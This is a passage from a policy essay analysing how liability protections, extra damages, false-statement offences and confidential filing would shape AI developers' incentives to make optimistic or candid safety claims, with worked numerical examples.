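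Directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can also be liable under Section 11 unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reason to question the safety team's evidence before the prospectus comes out. But the developer may leave a precise safety claim out of the prospectus and make it only in a model report, where investors would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. So a share sale could make the claims in the prospectus more careful without changing the claims that customers read.

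Investors are already suing over AI. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

### Four ways to combine the rules

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to link a company's disclosures to its later liability. Each discourages some kinds of optimistic claims but not others.

| Design | Optimism it reduces | Optimism it invites |
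|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for disclosure or certification | Silence about known risks | Vague reports that just meet the conditions, lenient certifiers |
| Extra damages for failing to investigate or disclose | Avoiding tests, hiding incidents | Easy tests by friendly evaluators |
| Heavier offence if death or injury follows false information | Deliberate misstatement, withholding facts | Vague wording |
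| Confidential filing | Omissions in reports to the regulator | Reassuring public claims alongside candid private ones |

### Legal protection in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products. In exchange, a developer would have to publish information about the model, including its design specifications. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

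Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make a similar case for regulation in general in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, arguing that unpredictable court judgments discourage useful activity. They think that if a regulator gathers information in advance and sets safety standards, compliance should sometimes reduce a company's liability and sometimes eliminate it. Their argument is stronger for a certificate that requires real testing than for protection that a developer can earn by publishing a document.

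Protection could remove the legal penalty for candour. In an earlier example, a candid record increased damages enough that optimism saved the developer $25 million. If candid developers paid nothing and optimistic ones lost their protection and paid $10 billion, optimism would instead cost $50 million at the same 0.5 percent chance of an incident. That is well short of the $200 million gain, but liability would at least favour candour. This effect depends on courts withdrawing protection from developers whose reports mislead, because optimism would otherwise cost those developers nothing.

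Full protection would also weaken the incentive to make the model safer. The developer in the earlier section made a $30 million repair because it saved $40 million in expected damages. With full protection, the repair would save it nothing in damages, so it might skip the repair and publish an accurate report on a more dangerous model. Protecting the developer only from punitive damages would be better, because it would still have to compensate victims and a candid record would be less likely to increase the damages it owes.

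Another problem is that certifiers would compete for clients if developers could choose among them, as New York's emissions testers did, and a strict certifier might lose business. The government could assign certifiers or repeat a sample of their tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution audits. The RISE Act would avoid this problem, but its protection applies to professional use, so it would have little effect on what developers say about weapons or loss of control.

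### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan proposes several forms of extra damages for failing to investigate. In one, a developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. This would encourage developers to report incidents but wouldn't directly affect what they claim before release. In another, the developer would pay extra if it hadn't hired competent and credibly independent outsiders to look for the relevant kind of risk. That could lead to better evidence before release and would make it harder to profit from avoiding a test.

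He would also consider penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it hadn't taken a precaution that a comparable company took and that might have prevented the harm. A company would then struggle to defend a weak test by arguing that nobody knew of a better one. But its rivals might avoid adopting an expensive test that would raise the standard for everyone.

Credible outsiders may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier companies founded many of the leading independent testing organizations and make up most of their staff, and that some may still own shares in those companies. The organizations also depend on the companies for access to models. A developer could hire such a group to avoid extra damages and still get a lenient evaluation.

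The larger problem is that a court can't take more than the developer has. If an optimistic claim doesn't change the chance of an incident, q, and brings in a gain of B, the payment that cancels the gain is

L_o = L_c + B / q

where L_o is the payment after an optimistic claim and L_c the payment after a candid one. With B = $200 million, q = 0.5 percent and L_c = $10 billion, the optimistic developer would have to pay $50 billion, which is everything it owns in the running example. If q is 0.1 percent, it would have to pay $210 billion.

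| Chance of an incident | Damages after a candid claim | Payment needed to cancel a $200 million gain | Largest gain that extra damages could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $2.45 billion |
| 0.5% | $10 billion | $50 billion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $210 billion | $40 million |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $250 billion | None |

The last column assumes that the developer has $50 billion in assets. In Schmitz's model, too, raising damages above a company's wealth doesn't change its behaviour. Extra damages can therefore work well for frequent incidents of moderate size, but they are weakest against optimistic claims about rare catastrophes, where compensation for the harm alone may use up all the developer's assets.

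Personal liability for directors could partly overcome this limit. Ramakrishnan suggests it for catastrophes at companies that hadn't hired independent evaluators. Suppose skipping the evaluation earns a company $200 million, and a director who owns 0.1 percent of the shares gains $200,000. If a catastrophe would cost her $100 million and had a 0.5 percent chance of happening, she would expect to lose $500,000, so she would insist on the evaluation. If the chance were 0.1 percent, she would expect to lose only $100,000 and might skip it. Insurance for directors would weaken the incentive further.

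Ramakrishnan himself doubts that changes like these can fully offset the incentives that liability creates. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now wants regulation as well, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while safety is still poorly understood.

### A heavier offence after a death or injury

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can commit an offence by giving false safety information about self-driving vehicles or withholding relevant information, and the offence is more serious if death or serious injury follows. A similar rule for AI would punish false safety statements more heavily if an incident followed. A truthful developer wouldn't face the heavier offence merely because its model caused harm.

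Such a rule is well suited to deterring deliberate misstatement. It also covers facts that the company withheld, which makes silence riskier. If the responsible managers could go to prison, their fear of punishment wouldn't depend on how much the company could pay. An honestly overconfident developer would be harder to deter because it wouldn't think its claims were false, although requiring it to check them carefully could help.

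The ordinary offence would probably do more than the heavier one to prevent optimistic claims about rare harms. Suppose a regulator has a 10 percent chance of exposing a false claim without any incident, and the claim has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to a death and a conviction. The additional punishment for the heavier offence would have to be 20 times the ordinary penalty to add as much expected punishment. The heavier offence's main practical value may be that prosecutors take false safety information more seriously after someone dies.

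Critics of false-statement rules worry that companies will respond by saying less. Evidence from securities law supports this worry, since companies disclosed less after investors sued them and lawyers now recommend less technical language. The British offence reduces part of this problem because it covers withheld information. But a developer could still mention a danger and call its probability "low", so a regulator would also need to specify what developers must report.

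Regulators may find the rule easier to enforce for vehicles than for AI models, because they can count crashes and compare them with the safety information they received. If a model helps a criminal build a weapon, investigators may not know which model it was or whether better information from the developer would have changed anything.

### Reports that only the regulator sees

Confidential filing keeps a developer's most sensitive findings from customers and rivals. New York's RAISE Act will combine it with public reports, according to Pao and colleagues. Developers will normally send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

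A developer gains less from an optimistic report when it is confidential, because customers never see it. If public optimism is worth $200 million because it attracts customers, the same optimism may be worth almost nothing in a confidential report. The developer still has a reason to reassure a regulator that could investigate it or ask for stricter laws, but rivals can't use its admissions to win business. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to disclose an unflattering test result or an uncertain estimate.

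It could also let the public version stay optimistic. A developer might tell the state that a safeguard failed one test in five, then tell customers that its safeguards are strong. Officials who read both statements could notice the difference, which makes the developer more likely to be exposed, but only if the state has enough staff to compare them and the authority to demand a correction. Otherwise customers learn nothing from what the developer told the regulator.

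Confidential documents may also become evidence. According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's new law requires that a large developer's officers and directors receive quarterly reports on internal warnings about catastrophic risk. If an incident later lowered the share price, investors could use those reports to argue that executives knew their public statements were false. This risk would deter false public claims but also give lawyers a reason to soften the internal reports, as lawyers did with cybersecurity risk assessments.

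Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by limiting how plaintiffs use the confidential version. For instance, they could allow it as evidence that a public statement was misleading but not that the developer was negligent. This could remove the $25 million advantage that optimism had in the earlier example. Victims would lose useful evidence of negligence, though, and the rule would have to leave the underlying test results available to them. Otherwise a developer could hide a damaging result from a court by putting it in a confidential report.
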